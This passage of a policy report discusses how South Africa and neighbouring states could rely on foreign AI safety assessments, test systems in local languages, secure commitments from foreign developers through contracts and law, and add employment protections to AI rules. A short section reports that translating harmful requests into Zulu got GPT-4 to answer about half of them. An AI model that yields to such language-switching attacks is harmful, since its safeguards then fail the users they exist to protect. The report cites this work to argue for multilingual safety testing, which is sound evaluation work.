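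The unit would then check when the assessor tested the model, how long it had, and whether the developer let it test without the usual safeguards. An assessor would learn much less from a few days with the public version than from several weeks with internal access.

Some findings apply abroad more readily than others. If a model can't help an expert design a dangerous virus in London, it probably can't do so in Pretoria either. But a test of its advice on British benefits doesn't show whether its advice on South African grants is sound. The unit should spend most of its time on findings that depend on local conditions, such as the language, the law and the people who will use the system.

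For the grants assistant, isiZulu speakers could write 150 test questions, including some that a distressed applicant or a fraudster might ask. Two people would grade each answer, which would take 25 hours in total if each spent five minutes per answer. If the questions were a random sample of what people ask and no answer failed, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 2%. That rate may be acceptable for an assistant that answers questions about office hours, but not for one that can stop a payment.

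The unit also has to decide when to depart from a foreign finding. It would have good reason to do so if the system used locally is a different version, fails a local test or is involved in a serious incident. The unit should act more readily on a foreign warning than on a foreign finding that a system is safe, because a danger found in one country may well exist in another, and a test that found no danger may have missed one.

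Regulators that depart from a foreign assessment they rely on need to record why. When Danks and colleagues compared 50 South African medicine labels with the foreign ones that reviewers had relied on, the section on pregnancy and breastfeeding differed in 84% of cases. The section on who should not take the medicine differed in 74%, and one label listed 13 extra warnings of this kind. Danks and colleagues suggest that South African reviewers were more cautious, didn't fully trust the foreign regulator, or were allowing for differences in the local population. Without recorded reasons, nobody can tell whether an addition protected patients or only took up time.

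### A sample reliance rule

A government could adopt a rule like this for public purchases and let sector regulators use it too. The time limits are suggestions.

1. **Responsibility.** The AI unit may use another body's findings, but it makes its own decision and answers for it.
2. **Accepted sources.** The unit publishes a list of the bodies it relies on, gives its reasons and reviews the list every year. A developer's own report counts as evidence but is not enough by itself for a high-risk system.
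3. **Same model.** The supplier states in writing which model version, safeguards and tools the buyer will get, and how these differ from what the assessor tested.
4. **Complete evidence.** The unit reads the full report where it can. If the developer withholds part of it, the unit records what is missing and does not assume that the missing part is favourable.
5. **Local check.** Before the system goes into use, the unit tests it in the main languages of its users and on the local tasks it will perform.
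6. **Departures.** The unit does not rely on a finding if the model differs in a way that matters, the local check fails or new evidence contradicts the finding. It explains its reasons in writing.
7. **Expiry.** Approval lasts six months. The supplier reports any major change to the model or its safeguards within five working days, and the unit then decides whether to repeat its checks.
8. **Warnings.** If a listed body withdraws a finding or reports a serious danger, the unit reviews its decision within 72 hours. It can tell the buyer to suspend the system in the meantime.
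9. **Publication.** The unit publishes a two-page summary of what it relied on, what it tested and who paid the assessor.

### How much work reliance would save

In the earlier example of a 12-person team, a full assessment took 80 hours, so 100 assessments took 8,000 hours. Suppose a quarter of the systems qualify for an abridged review that takes half as long, as SAHPRA's part of the chemistry and manufacturing review did. The total falls to 7,000 hours, a saving of only an eighth, because the team still has to assess the other 75 systems in full.

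AI has one advantage over medicines here, because many systems use the same few models. Suppose 30 of the 80 hours go on the underlying model and 50 on the system built with it, and the 100 systems use only five models. The team could examine each model once and reuse the result, for a total of 5,150 hours. Foreign reports on those models would save more time. A unit should therefore start by finding out which models the country's ministries and banks use most.

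### Where the comparison with medicines is weak

A medicine can stay the same for decades, whereas developers replace their leading models within months. An abridged review that took 446 days, as SAHPRA's did, would be useless for a model that its developer might withdraw before the review ended. Medical devices are a closer comparison because they also change quickly. IMDRF (2026), an international forum of device regulators, recommends reliance for devices partly because their growing complexity and rapid development strain regulators' resources. A unit can partly keep up with new models by reviewing only what has changed, but a new model may have abilities that nobody thought to test in the old one.

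Confidentiality may be a bigger problem for AI than it was for medicines. SAHPRA responded to its failed requests by signing cooperation agreements with foreign regulators, and South Africa could seek a similar agreement with the EU's AI Office. But WHO notes that sharing a confidential report can require the manufacturer's consent, and an AI developer may also worry that details of a weakness will help attackers. Small firms would have particular difficulty, because a start-up in Durban that builds on an American model cannot see the developer's private tests, just as a generics company cannot see a rival's file.

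The UK institute and private assessors also depend on developers, because they generally need the developer's permission to test a model before release. An assessor may fear losing access to later models if it publishes harsh findings. Its reports are still useful, and critical ones are especially credible, but the unit should ask whether the developer could edit or delay the report. It should also give more weight to findings that two assessors reached independently.

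### Safety in languages other than English

A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may comply in another language. In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach translated 520 harmful requests into several languages and sent them to GPT-4. The model gave harmful answers to about 53% of the requests in Zulu and under 1% in English. Developers have since improved their safeguards, so the figures don't describe current models, but the test would be cheap to repeat.

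More recent evidence suggests that the problem persists. In a 2025 review of nearly 300 papers on language-model safety, Yong and colleagues found that researchers had paid little attention even to widely used languages other than English. The same year, Singapore's AI safety institute led a test of two open-weight models in ten languages, with Kenya among the participants. They used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts and found that safeguards varied in strength with the language and the type of harm. The reliability of AI graders also varied, so a unit that uses one model to grade another's isiZulu answers should have people check a sample.

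A good test needs more than translation. In *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, Dias describes how evaluators in India adapted a well-known English test for social bias. The original covered categories such as race, religion and gender but not caste, a common basis for discrimination in India. The evaluators removed questions that made no sense in India and added new ones, which other people checked for relevance. Before they could test any models, they also had to translate the questions into seven languages, have human translators check the results and develop new ways of scoring the answers.

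Africa has somewhere between 1,500 and 3,000 languages, so no country can test AI systems in all of them. A South African unit could start with isiZulu, isiXhosa and Afrikaans, the most common home languages, and add others when a public service depends on them. People also mix languages in a single message, which a test made of sentences translated into one language would miss.

### Sharing evaluators across a region

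Countries that share a language could use the same AI safety test in that language. For example, Kiswahili speakers live in Kenya, Tanzania and several neighbouring countries, and Botswana and South Africa both have many Setswana speakers.

Existing international bodies can help these countries, but none would test AI systems for them. The African Union adopted a continental AI strategy in July 2024. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes the strategy as non-binding guidance that could lead to a binding agreement later. The strategy covers risks that European rules emphasise less, such as pollution from data centres and the loss of indigenous knowledge. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to summarise research on AI each year. Its reports could help a small unit decide what to look for, but the panel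 won't test the grants agency's assistant.

Kenya was the only African founding member of the international network of AI safety institutes, which began work in November 2024. Membership lets Kenyan officials learn testing methods through joint exercises. Kenya could extend the benefits to nearby countries outside the network by training their evaluators.

A regional evaluation unit would go further. If it employed ten specialists at the R1 million a year assumed earlier and the 16 southern African countries split the cost equally, each would pay R625,000 a year, less than it would pay for one specialist of its own. Dias reports that access to closed models for testing can also cost thousands of dollars, and only 33 countries have data centres able to train or run AI. South Africa is one of them, which makes it a plausible host for the unit.

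The joint medicine reviews offer lessons for designing such a unit. It should have one office to receive and track requests, since ZaZiBoNa's members complained that they lacked one. Members should also promise to act on a finding, or explain why not, within a fixed period such as 30 days. Otherwise a national office could leave the results of a quick regional test unused for a year. Sithole and colleagues also recommend separating training from assessment, because some countries had sent inexperienced staff to do the reviews.

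The region shouldn't wait for a continent-wide treaty. The African Medicines Agency's treaty dates from 2019, but by early 2026 only 32 of the African Union's 55 members had ratified it and joint reviews were still at an early or pilot stage, according to *Substandard and Falsified Medicines, Regulatory Capacity and Public Health*. Three or four willing countries could begin with a signed memorandum, as ZaZiBoNa's founders did. They would need to pay for core staff themselves, because Niyibizi and colleagues found that dependence on donors was a recurring weakness of joint medicine regulation.

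### Who decides what to test

Critics object that this kind of cooperation leaves poorer countries following other people's rules. Okolo and Raji argue that Western governments and companies dominate global AI governance, and that frameworks such as the EU's AI Act are gaining influence without input from most of the countries they will affect. Relying on foreign safety tests could make this worse, because a government that uses them also accepts somebody else's view of which dangers matter, and may not notice that the tests leave out caste or a local form of fraud.

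Supporters of reliance can reply that refusing to use foreign tests would leave the unit with less information and more work, without giving South Africa any more influence over those tests. The regulator still makes the decision, and its staff can learn from the reports they read. SAHPRA's reviewers told Danks and colleagues that foreign assessments had taught new staff how to evaluate a medicine and write better questions. Few African regulators could have provided equivalent assessments. *Charting a new course* reports that, as of October 2025, WHO had placed no African medicines regulator on its list of reference authorities.

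The reply is convincing about using foreign evidence but less so about gaining influence. A country can rely on foreign tests for years without gaining any say in their design. It would have a better chance of getting that say if it produced something the other institutes lack. A southern African unit could build tests in isiZulu and Setswana, publish enough of the questions for others to check the method, and keep the rest private so that developers can't train their models on them. Institutes in London or Singapore could then run those tests on new models before release, when the developer can still fix any problems they find.

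## Obtaining commitments from developers based abroad

Even a unit that makes good use of foreign assessments needs the developer to report serious incidents, provide an emergency contact, let it test the model in local languages and warn it before withdrawing the model. A government can't easily order a company with no local office to do any of this, but it can ask as a customer, work through firms it already licenses, or use laws that apply to anyone selling to its citizens. The table lists these tools roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

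| Tool | Main cost to the state | What it can obtain | How a developer can avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing conditions | Legal work and perhaps fewer bidders | Incident notices, language tests, continuity and an emergency contact for systems the state buys | Not bidding, or selling through a reseller that can't bind it |
| Duties on local deployers | Supervisors' time and higher prices for firms | The same commitments for banks, hospitals and phone companies | Offering only its standard terms |
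| Local representative | A law and a small register | An address for legal papers and a contact for emergencies | Naming someone with no authority |
| Competition and consumer law | Years of investigation and appeals | Fairer terms, honest claims and sometimes a settlement | Appealing, or threatening to leave |
| Market access conditions | Lost services and possible trade retaliation | Tests, reports or continuity from every developer that stays | Leaving, while people reach the service through foreign connections |
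| Joint demands | Years of diplomacy | Tests and reports that no member could get alone | Offering one member a separate deal |

### Conditions in public contracts

A ministry has some leverage over a developer when it is about to buy the developer's product. It can also set conditions on the purchase without waiting for an AI law, as Japan does with its check sheets. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer suggest in *Global AI Governance* that states could pool their purchases to gain bargaining power, though they are unsure whether the investment would pay off.

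Ministries often buy from a local reseller and have no contract with the developer. The reseller can promise a refund but can't guarantee support from the developer's engineers abroad. It should therefore show which commitments the developer has made in writing and which come only from the reseller. A government could start from these sample clauses and adjust the time limits.

1. **Model.** The supplier names the developer, the model and the version. It gives 30 days' notice of a planned change and reports an urgent safety change within five working days.
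2. **Incidents.** The supplier reports a serious incident within 72 hours, or within six hours if attackers have taken over the system. It passes on any warning that the developer sends to other customers about the same model.
3. **Emergency contact.** The supplier names a person, available at any hour, who can suspend the system. The buyer tests the number twice a year.
4. **Language tests.** The buyer's evaluators may test the system in its users' main languages before launch and after each major change, and may publish the results. The supplier corrects serious failures before launch.
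5. **Equal documents.** The supplier provides every safety document that it or the developer gives to similar customers in the European Union.
6. **Continuity.** The supplier gives six months' notice before ending the service and helps move the work elsewhere. If a foreign government forces an earlier withdrawal, the supplier tells the buyer within 24 hours.
7. **Records and data.** The supplier keeps activity logs for a year and opens them to investigators. Nobody trains a model on the buyer's data without written consent.
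8. **Payment.** The buyer holds back 10% of each payment until the supplier has met clauses 3, 4 and 5.
9. **Disputes.** Local law applies, and the supplier keeps an address in the country for legal papers.

The fifth clause requires little extra work because the documents already exist, but continuity is harder to secure. On a contract worth R12 million a year, the buyer would hold back R1.2 million, which matters to a reseller in Pretoria but not to a frontier developer. A grants agency should therefore have another way to answer questions and make payments, whatever the contract's terms.

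Strict clauses can also shut out local firms. A start-up with five employees can't make an American developer sign anything, so it would lose every tender to a multinational. For low-risk systems, the buyer could accept the developer's published documents and require only the clauses that the start-up can meet itself.

### Passing duties up through local firms

Public contracts don't cover the chatbot a bank buys for its own customers, but the bank supervisor can require the bank to obtain similar terms. Hacker and colleagues think states can enforce such duties well, because local courts can reach the firms that deploy AI. They also expect deployers to support rules on developers, since those rules would give deployers safer products and make developers share the liability. Firms that comply have a reason to report competitors that don't.

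Their argument assumes a market with many competing deployers, none of them powerful enough to resist the regulator. South African banking doesn't fit this well, because five banks hold about 90% of the industry's assets. But that concentration could help in bargaining with developers. If the supervisor published one standard clause for all five banks, a developer that rejected it would be turning down most of the market rather than one medium-sized bank.

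If a developer still refuses, the supervisor could limit what banks do with its model, for example by allowing them to use it to draft letters but not to decide who gets a loan. This would protect borrowers even if the developer never changes its terms.

### A representative in the country

A local representative is a person or firm that accepts legal papers and answers officials on a foreign company's behalf. The EU's AI Act requires most general-purpose model developers based outside the EU to appoint one, and South Korea requires large foreign AI companies to name a domestic agent. India's rules for large social media platforms go further by requiring a resident compliance officer and a contact available at all hours.

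A duty to name a local legal representative needs a penalty that a foreign company will notice. In August 2024 a Brazilian Supreme Court judge ordered internet providers to block the social network X, which had closed its office in the country and failed to name a representative. X returned in October after naming one, paying its fines and obeying the court's orders to block certain accounts. X had millions of users to lose in Brazil, but a developer with a few thousand paying customers in Botswana might ignore a similar order, or appoint a law firm that only forwards letters.

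### Competition and consumer cases

Governments can use consumer law against a foreign company that misleads customers or imposes unfair terms, and competition law to stop a dominant company from shutting out rivals. Neither requires a new AI regulator. In 2024 Nigeria's competition and consumer commission fined Meta $220 million over its treatment of WhatsApp users and their data, and a tribunal upheld the fine the next year. Meta warned in court papers that it might have to shut down Facebook and Instagram in Nigeria, but the services stayed online.

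In November 2025, South Africa's Competition Commission concluded its inquiry into digital platforms and news media with a negotiated R688 million package from Google to support local media.

Consumer law would be much less useful for obtaining safety tests than for punishing false claims. An authority could penalize a developer for falsely claiming that its model is safe for children, but it would struggle to use the same law to make the developer test whether the model can help someone make biological weapons. Consumer cases are also slow, so a country needs another way to get urgent notice of incidents.

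### Withheld products and joint demands

A government can require foreign developers to meet conditions, such as incident reporting, in exchange for access to its market. If a developer refuses, the government has to block the service or back down. Some people will get around a block by connecting through another country, and a block has no effect on copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

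Developers sometimes withhold products. In July 2024 Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' posts, and Meta temporarily suspended its generative AI tools there. The ANPD lifted the order at the end of August after Meta agreed to notify users and make it easier for them to object. Namibia would be less likely to obtain such changes, because Meta could do without its roughly three million people for much longer than it could do without Brazil's 210 million.

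Developers would find it harder to abandon a group of countries than a single one. Hacker and colleagues argue that states without frontier developers can influence foreign ones only by cooperating, mainly through international technical standards. National standards bodies usually have one vote each, and small countries have more influence in the technical discussions than they would get by passing laws that apply abroad. Hacker and colleagues still expect some states to remain much more powerful than others.

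Experts disagree about how soon such cooperation could work. Schwab and colleagues cite a Chatham House study that concludes that meaningful global coordination will become feasible only after a cross-border AI crisis. They also cite Hodes, who thinks voluntary commitments could gradually develop into shared tests and market expectations. Southern African governments could seek voluntary commitments through a short list of requests, such as one regional emergency contact and permission to publish tests in shared languages. They would have to agree not to accept private deals that excluded the others. Otherwise, the developer could offer cheap licences to the first government that accepted a separate deal.

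### Can countries without developers influence them?

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Anton Leicht argues that attempts to constrain frontier developers from abroad are failing. He argues that such laws work best the first time, when officials negotiate them quietly and companies build their systems around them before politicians take much notice. The EU's data protection law succeeded partly for this reason. Now AI is politically prominent, and the US government watches closely for foreign rules on American technology companies. If a rule becomes a serious burden, Leicht expects the developer to enlist the US government's help in avoiding it.

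Leicht also argues that a country has limited influence over the United States, and that any it uses to push for frontier regulation for the world's benefit can't be used for its own needs. He would rather it prepared for AI-assisted crime and protected its economy. If AI moves income from local workers to American companies, the US government can tax those companies and redistribute the money, while a country without a frontier developer has few ways to recover it. That concern is especially relevant where millions of people are already out of work.

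Hacker and colleagues accept that regulating foreign developers is far harder than regulating local deployers, and that only a few states can enforce their rules abroad. But they say that deployers can't fix every risk in a general-purpose model, so other countries still have an interest in influencing how developers build it. They think the attempt is worthwhile, whereas Leicht thinks it wastes money and goodwill.

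Events since Leicht wrote partly support each side. The EU again delayed its rules for high-risk AI systems, but not its duties on powerful models, which the AI Office can now enforce. Leicht had already conceded that the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice was an effective tool. His prediction concerns what happens when enforcement becomes expensive for an American company, so an order to change or withdraw a leading model would test it best.

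Much of what a middle-income government needs doesn't depend on who is right in this dispute. Leicht objects to rules that aim to change how companies develop AI, but he wants governments to pursue conditions on local use. Requiring developers to report incidents, or to have an assistant tested in isiZulu before a grants agency buys it, would be such a condition. The dispute matters more if South Africa wants to require a developer to test a model for biological weapons risks before release. South Africa would probably fail if it acted alone, and its officials could do more by contributing to a shared standard.

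Others propose harder bargaining. The blogger guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, suggests a coalition that pools its control over parts of the AI supply chain and demands access to frontier models in return. Forethought's *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced* recommends that countries insist on the same commercial terms as American companies and turn to China if the United States refuses. These plans suit countries that make chips or chipmaking equipment. Reed reports that Leicht himself favours a group of democracies building their own frontier models for about $500 billion over four years, far more than southern Africa could pay.

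### Whether European rules protect people elsewhere

If EU rules make models safer everywhere, a small country can save its influence for other things. Christoph (2026), whom Schwab and colleagues cite, argues that developers can keep one model and vary only the paperwork. Christoph contrasts AI with the EU's data protection law. To comply with that law, companies rebuilt the systems that store data and record consent, and running a weaker system for other markets no longer made economic sense.

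Iradukunda argued in 2025, by contrast, that the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice are part of the model and so reach other countries too. This argument applies only to developers that sign the Code, which Meta refused to do in 2025. Christoph also makes an exception for frontier models, because reducing their risks may eventually require changing the models themselves, but thinks the EU will shape them only if it specifies its requirements early enough.

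The two arguments therefore conflict less than they seem to. Whether a European safeguard reaches Windhoek depends mostly on where the developer puts it.

| Safeguard | Where the developer puts it | Does it reach a user in Windhoek? |
|---|---|---|
| Training to refuse dangerous requests | In the model | Probably, but it may work less well in local languages |
| Content filters and account checks | In software around the model | Only if the developer switches them on there |
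| Risk assessments and instructions | In documents | Only if the developer publishes or sends them |
| Incident reports | In a procedure for telling European officials | Only if a local law or contract requires them |

A regulator can cheaply test whether a developer's service protects users in its country as well as users elsewhere. Evaluators could send the same 200 harmful requests from accounts in Windhoek and Dublin. If the service refused 190 in Dublin but only 160 in Windhoek, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance, and the regulator could ask the developer to explain it. Matching results would show that both cities get similar protection on those requests, but Namibia would still need a clause such as the one on equal documents to obtain the risk assessment and the right to hear about incidents.

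### Brazil's digital markets bill and US tariffs

Brazil's experience shows how a dispute over technology rules can come to involve trade. On December 3, 2026, the lower house approved a bill on competition in digital markets, which is separate from the stalled AI bill. It would let Cade, the competition authority, impose duties on the largest platforms before anyone proved that they had broken the law (Ribeiro, 2026, *House to vote on Big Tech rules*).

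Brazil's bill on competition in digital markets would apply only to corporate groups with annual revenue above R$50 billion (about $9 billion) worldwide or at least R$5 billion in Brazil, according to the lower house's own account, Câmara dos Deputados' *Câmara aprova projeto que regulamenta concorrência de mercados digitais*. Cade would then consider whether the group controls access to a digital ecosystem and meets six further criteria, including market power from network effects and control over large amounts of data. Meta, Amazon, Apple, Google's parent Alphabet and Microsoft could all qualify. They might have to account for how they use data, rank products and set prices, according to La Nación's *Diputados de Brasil aprueban proyecto para regular la competencia en los mercados* (2026).

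A company that sells only an AI model could pass the revenue test without controlling such an ecosystem. The reported duties concern competition and don't include AI safety tests. Brazil faced trade pressure over fairly ordinary economic regulation, so demanding that frontier developers change their models could provoke at least as much.

The United States had already imposed a 25% tariff on certain Brazilian goods in July. The US trade office cited complaints about digital trade, electronic payments, ethanol, corruption and illegal logging (USTR, 2026). The digital part of its finding was based on court orders to remove online content and on favourable treatment of Pix, Brazil's public payment system, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of the United States Trade Representative determined content removal orders*. The digital markets bill was therefore not the original reason for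 the tariff.

The bill soon became part of the dispute. On July 23, twenty Republican members of the US Congress asked the trade office to act against it, calling its measures "openly discriminatory" (ISTOÉ, *EUA criticam lei digital brasileira*, 2026). In Brazil, the president of the lower house held back the vote because right-wing and centrist parties feared the bill would open the way to content regulation. *Brazil Shelves Big Tech Antitrust Bill Under US Pressure* (Silva, 2026) reported in August that the government had paused the bill because of tariff threats, opposition manoeuvres and lobbying. The same day, *Brazil Narrows Big Tech Bill, Cuts Who It Covers* reported that new combined criteria had reduced the number of companies covered. In mid-November, deputies were still negotiating changes under US pressure (Verenicz, *Sob pressão dos EUA, Câmara negocia mudanças em projeto*,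 2026).

On November 25 the United States proposed a further 10% tariff on Brazilian aircraft and an additional tariff on sugar. Xinhua's *U.S. proposes new tariffs on Brazilian imports* (2026) quotes the US trade representative as saying this would "help bring Brazil to the table". Washington had exempted aircraft from the July tariff, so it could now threaten to remove the exemption. In a reply published in Panamerican Dispatch's *Trump Weaponizes Tariffs Against PIX, Brazil’s Instant Payment System* (2026), the Brazilian government accused Washington of trying to change Brazil's rules on Pix and digital trade and said Brazil would not give in. The proposal is open for comment until December 30, with a hearing on January 14.

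Eight days after the new threat, the deputies passed the bill. Câmara dos Deputados' *Câmara conclui votação do projeto que regulamenta concorrência de mercados digitais* lists amendments the deputies rejected, including one that would have required a final conviction before Cade could designate a company and another that would have given Congress the final decision. The bill still needs the Senate's approval. US pressure probably helped to delay and narrow the bill, but domestic opposition did too, and nobody can separate the two effects with confidence.

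Avoiding digital markets laws wouldn't remove the risk of US tariffs. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 Investigation into Brazil’s Acts, Policies, and Practices* notes that the US trade office has also listed Brazil's data protection law as a trade barrier. Reuters' *US imposes new 25% tariffs on Brazil, expands exemptions list* (2026) described the July tariff on Brazil as the start of a wave that could affect dozens of countries.

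Where unemployment is high, officials should estimate how many jobs retaliation could eliminate. Suppose, using invented figures, that a tariff would cut exports by $500 million a year and that every $50,000 of exports supports one job. The country would lose 10,000 jobs, mostly on farms and in factories unconnected to AI. Even a one-in-ten chance of that is an expected loss of 1,000 jobs, which is a lot to risk for an emergency contact that a purchasing contract could also provide. Contract conditions that apply equally to American, Chinese and local suppliers are also harder to call discriminatory than a revenue threshold that catches mainly American companies.

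### Agreements between developers and governments

A government can also negotiate directly with a developer. Chatham House, a London think tank, recommends formal partnerships in which a country offers a specialised strength in return for guaranteed long-term access to advanced models or computing power. South Africa could offer skilled evaluators and well-made tests in its languages, which developers need to make their products work there.

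The agreements signed so far create few enforceable duties. The UK's memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind cover the use of AI in public services and cooperation with the UK's AI Security Institute, but they aren't legally binding. El Salvador, a middle-income country, announced a partnership with xAI in December 2025 to bring the chatbot Grok to more than a million pupils. The announcement described the rollout and joint work on using AI in classrooms, but did not mention a duty to report incidents or a guarantee of service if the company changed its plans.

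A government has the most bargaining power when a developer offers its product free or cheaply, because the developer wants the users and the publicity. Once a million pupils depend on one chatbot, switching becomes expensive and the developer has less reason to make concessions. Before the launch, the education ministry should therefore ask for the emergency contact, the language tests and the notice period. It should also publish the full agreement so that neighbouring countries can ask for the same terms. It shouldn't accept free licences in exchange for a promise not to regulate, since it may not know what rules it needs until pupils have used the chatbot for a year.

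## Writing employment duties into AI rules

Employment duties apply mainly to local employers, so a state can enforce them without influence over foreign developers. It can require a Durban call centre to consult staff before cutting jobs, or pay the centre to hire beginners. Such duties need care where unemployment is high, because making staff expensive to dismiss can also make employers slower to hire.

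The enforcement bodies in the table are South African. The Commission for Conciliation, Mediation and Arbitration (CCMA) is a free public service that settles workplace disputes.

| Duty | How it works | Who would enforce it | How it could backfire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workforce impact assessment | The employer estimates how many jobs a system will remove | Labour department | Consultants write standard reports, and small firms hide staff or software |
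| Notice and consultation | The employer discusses alternatives with staff before dismissing anyone | CCMA and Labour Court | Firms prefer contractors to permanent staff |
| Retraining | The employer pays for a course or contributes to a fund | Labour department | Dismissal costs rise, and courses may not lead to jobs |
| Human review | A person reconsiders an automated rejection or dismissal | Information Regulator and CCMA | Employers stop advertising and recruit through friends |
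| Data labelling standards | Labellers get minimum pay, breaks and counselling | Labour inspectors and courts | Clients move the work to another country or to unregistered home workers |
| Automation levy | Firms pay tax on technology that replaces staff | Revenue service | Firms delay useful technology or move work abroad |
| Hiring incentive | Firms pay less tax for each young worker they employ | Revenue service | Firms claim for people they would have hired anyway, and informal firms get nothing |

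### The workforce clauses in Kenya's bill

Kenya's AI bill, which a Senate committee wants to shelve, deals with jobs at length. According to the law firm Oraro's account of the text, clause 32 requires anyone who designs or deploys an AI system to do so in a way that "enhances rather than replaces human capabilities". A qualified person must also be able to override decisions that affect rights or safety.

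It is hard to tell what clause 32 would forbid. An assistant that helps call-centre agents answer more calls enhances their capabilities, but the centre may then need fewer agents. A minister would define "enhances" later, and the bill's list of offences doesn't include replacing people.

Clause 33 is more concrete. If a system is likely to affect employment, its provider or deployer must assess the impact, including possible job losses, and take measures such as reskilling. Failing to assess the impact is an offence punishable by a fine of up to KSh5 million and up to two years in prison.

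The offence refers to an assessment "under section 32", although the duty is in clause 33, and the penalties apply to offences under section 34, which is about public bodies. Courts usually read criminal laws narrowly, so a defence lawyer could make good use of these drafting errors.

Larger gaps would remain even if the numbers were corrected. Clause 33 sets no deadline for the assessment, so a bank could assess the job losses after its clerks had left, and it doesn't require the bank to send the assessment to anyone. A firm that predicted 200 job losses and offered no retraining would not commit this offence, which covers only the failure to assess.

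*Kenya's AI Bill Must Put Workers at the Centre* (Otiato, 2026) calls the bill's workforce clauses weak and largely procedural. Employers would not have to prevent job losses, compensate people or consult unions, and unions would have no guaranteed seat on the advisory committee. *The Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (Latif, 2026) is less critical of the workforce clause but points out that the bill gives injured people no right to claim damages. Any fine would go to the state, so a worker dismissed without an assessment would receive none of it.

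The clause also sets no minimum threshold, so a shop that replaced its only bookkeeper with software would apparently need an assessment. The Standard's *Inside Karen Nyamu's Artificial Intelligence Bill* suggests exempting start-ups with a turnover below KSh100 million from the bill's full compliance audits. A threshold based on the number of jobs at risk, such as ten jobs, would work better for this duty, because a firm with a small turnover may still employ many people.

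### Who is the provider when the model is foreign?

Suppose a Nairobi bank wants to answer complaints with software built on an American model. Kenya's bill defines a provider as someone who develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. If the bank commissions the software and puts it into service under its own name, the bank is the provider. If it buys a finished product from a Kenyan firm, that firm is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

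The American company supplied the model but not the complaints system, so it probably has no duty in either case. If it sold the bank its own chatbot, it would formally be a provider.

Lawyers describe the bill's reach differently. In *Kenya* (2026), Bowmans expects it to cover international businesses operating in the Kenyan market. Latif argues that the definitions and inspection powers assume a person or company within Kenya's jurisdiction, so they don't cover the maker of a foreign model. In practice, the Commissioner could inspect a multinational's Nairobi office but not a developer that only sells access online.

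This gap matters less for jobs than for safety testing. The bank, unlike the American developer, can know whether it will use the software to clear a backlog or to dismiss 200 clerks. Drafters should therefore require the employer to assess job losses. If a rule places that duty on the "provider or deployer", each company may leave the work to the other.

### What Brazil's Senate removed

An earlier version of Brazil's AI bill had rules to contain mass layoffs and gave workers a part in assessing how high-risk systems affect fundamental rights. On November 28, 2024, Eduardo Gomes, the senator in charge of the text, removed both at the request of the National Confederation of Industry, according to *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* (Zanatta and Rielli, 2024). Another senator then proposed an amendment to delete the remaining worker protections, arguing that they would create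 bureaucracy and hinder adoption, but Gomes rejected it.

The text the Senate committee approved in December kept some milder measures. Regulators would work with the labour ministry on guidelines to limit job losses, encourage collective agreements and support training. AI used in hiring, promotion or dismissal would count as high-risk, so the bill's rights to an explanation and human review would apply. Zanatta and Rielli of Data Privacy Brasil, which contributed to the original draft, supported the compromise even though it dropped stronger measures.

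Congress has not passed a version of the bill that restores the layoff rules, because the bill has stalled in the Chamber of Deputies. The rules could return through labour law instead. Senator Paulo Paim said at a hearing that a new labour statute he is preparing would have a chapter on AI (Senado Federal, 2025). Brazil's 1988 constitution promises workers protection from automation, but it leaves the details to a law that Congress had not passed by the end of 2025.

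### South Africa's retrenchment procedure

South Africa's Labour Relations Act of 1995 permits retrenchment, which is dismissal for an employer's "economic, technological, structural or similar needs", so the Act already covers layoffs caused by AI.

Under section 189, an employer contemplating retrenchment must write to the union, or to the employees if they have no union. The notice must give the reasons, the alternatives considered, the number of people affected and the proposed way of choosing them. Both sides must then try to agree on how to avoid or reduce the dismissals.

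Section 189A adds rules for larger job cuts at firms with more than 50 employees. It would apply to a call centre with 300 agents that planned to dismiss 20. A CCMA facilitator can lead the talks, and the employer generally has to wait 60 days before giving notice of dismissal. Severance pay is at least one week's wages for each completed year. An agent who earned R8,000 a month and had worked there for four years would receive a minimum of about R7,400.

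This procedure doesn't help beginners who are never hired or freelancers who lose work. It may also start too late. An employer could sign a three-year contract for AI agents before it admits to contemplating retrenchment, so talks with the union would begin after the money was committed. A short amendment could require talks before an employer signs a contract likely to remove 20 or more jobs. The notice could also state which tasks the AI will do, so the CCMA could count such cases without a new agency.

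### AI and dismissals in other countries

Chinese arbitrators have been stricter about AI as a reason for dismissal. China's labour law lets an employer end a contract if a major change in "objective circumstances" makes the contract impossible to perform and the two sides can't agree on new terms. In a case that Beijing's labour authorities published in December 2025, a company had automated the collection of map data and dismissed a man who did it by hand. The arbitrators ruled the dismissal unlawful because adopting AI was the company's own choice. South African courts would struggle to reach the same result, because South Africa's Act expressly accepts technological reasons for dismissal.

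In South Korea, workplaces with at least 30 employees must have a council of workers and managers, which discusses new technology, among other subjects. Management can still introduce the technology without the workers' agreement.

The EU's AI Act requires employers to inform workers before using a high-risk system on them, but this and other duties have been delayed until December 2027. A separate directive requires that a person, not an algorithm, make any decision to suspend or dismiss drivers and couriers who work through apps. Member states had until December 2, 2026, to write the directive into national law.

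In March 2025, New York State added a box to its mass-layoff form for employers to tick if automation had contributed to the layoffs. About a year later, press reports had found no company that ticked it. Companies may have feared bad publicity, or AI may have played little part. Illinois has required employers since January 2026 to tell people when they use AI in hiring or dismissal. California's governor vetoed a bill in 2025 that would have barred employers from relying solely on software to dismiss someone.

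### The cost of human review

Reviewing every automated rejection would be expensive where hundreds of people apply for each job. Suppose software rejects 780 of 800 applicants. A recruiter who spent ten minutes on each rejection would need 130 hours to review them all. If reviews were done only on request, and 5% of rejected applicants asked for one, the recruiter would need six and a half hours.

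A right to human review on request is therefore affordable for most employers. It needs to cover software that recommends rejections as well as software that makes the final decision. Otherwise, an employer can avoid the duty by having a clerk approve the software's recommendations without reading them. South Africa's existing limits on solely automated decisions have this weakness. The reviewer should read the application before seeing the software's score.

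South African employees already have more protection than job applicants. An employer that dismisses someone for poor work needs a fair reason and must hear the employee's side. The Commission for Conciliation, Mediation and Arbitration (CCMA) is unlikely to accept a score that nobody can explain.

### Do dismissal rules reduce hiring?

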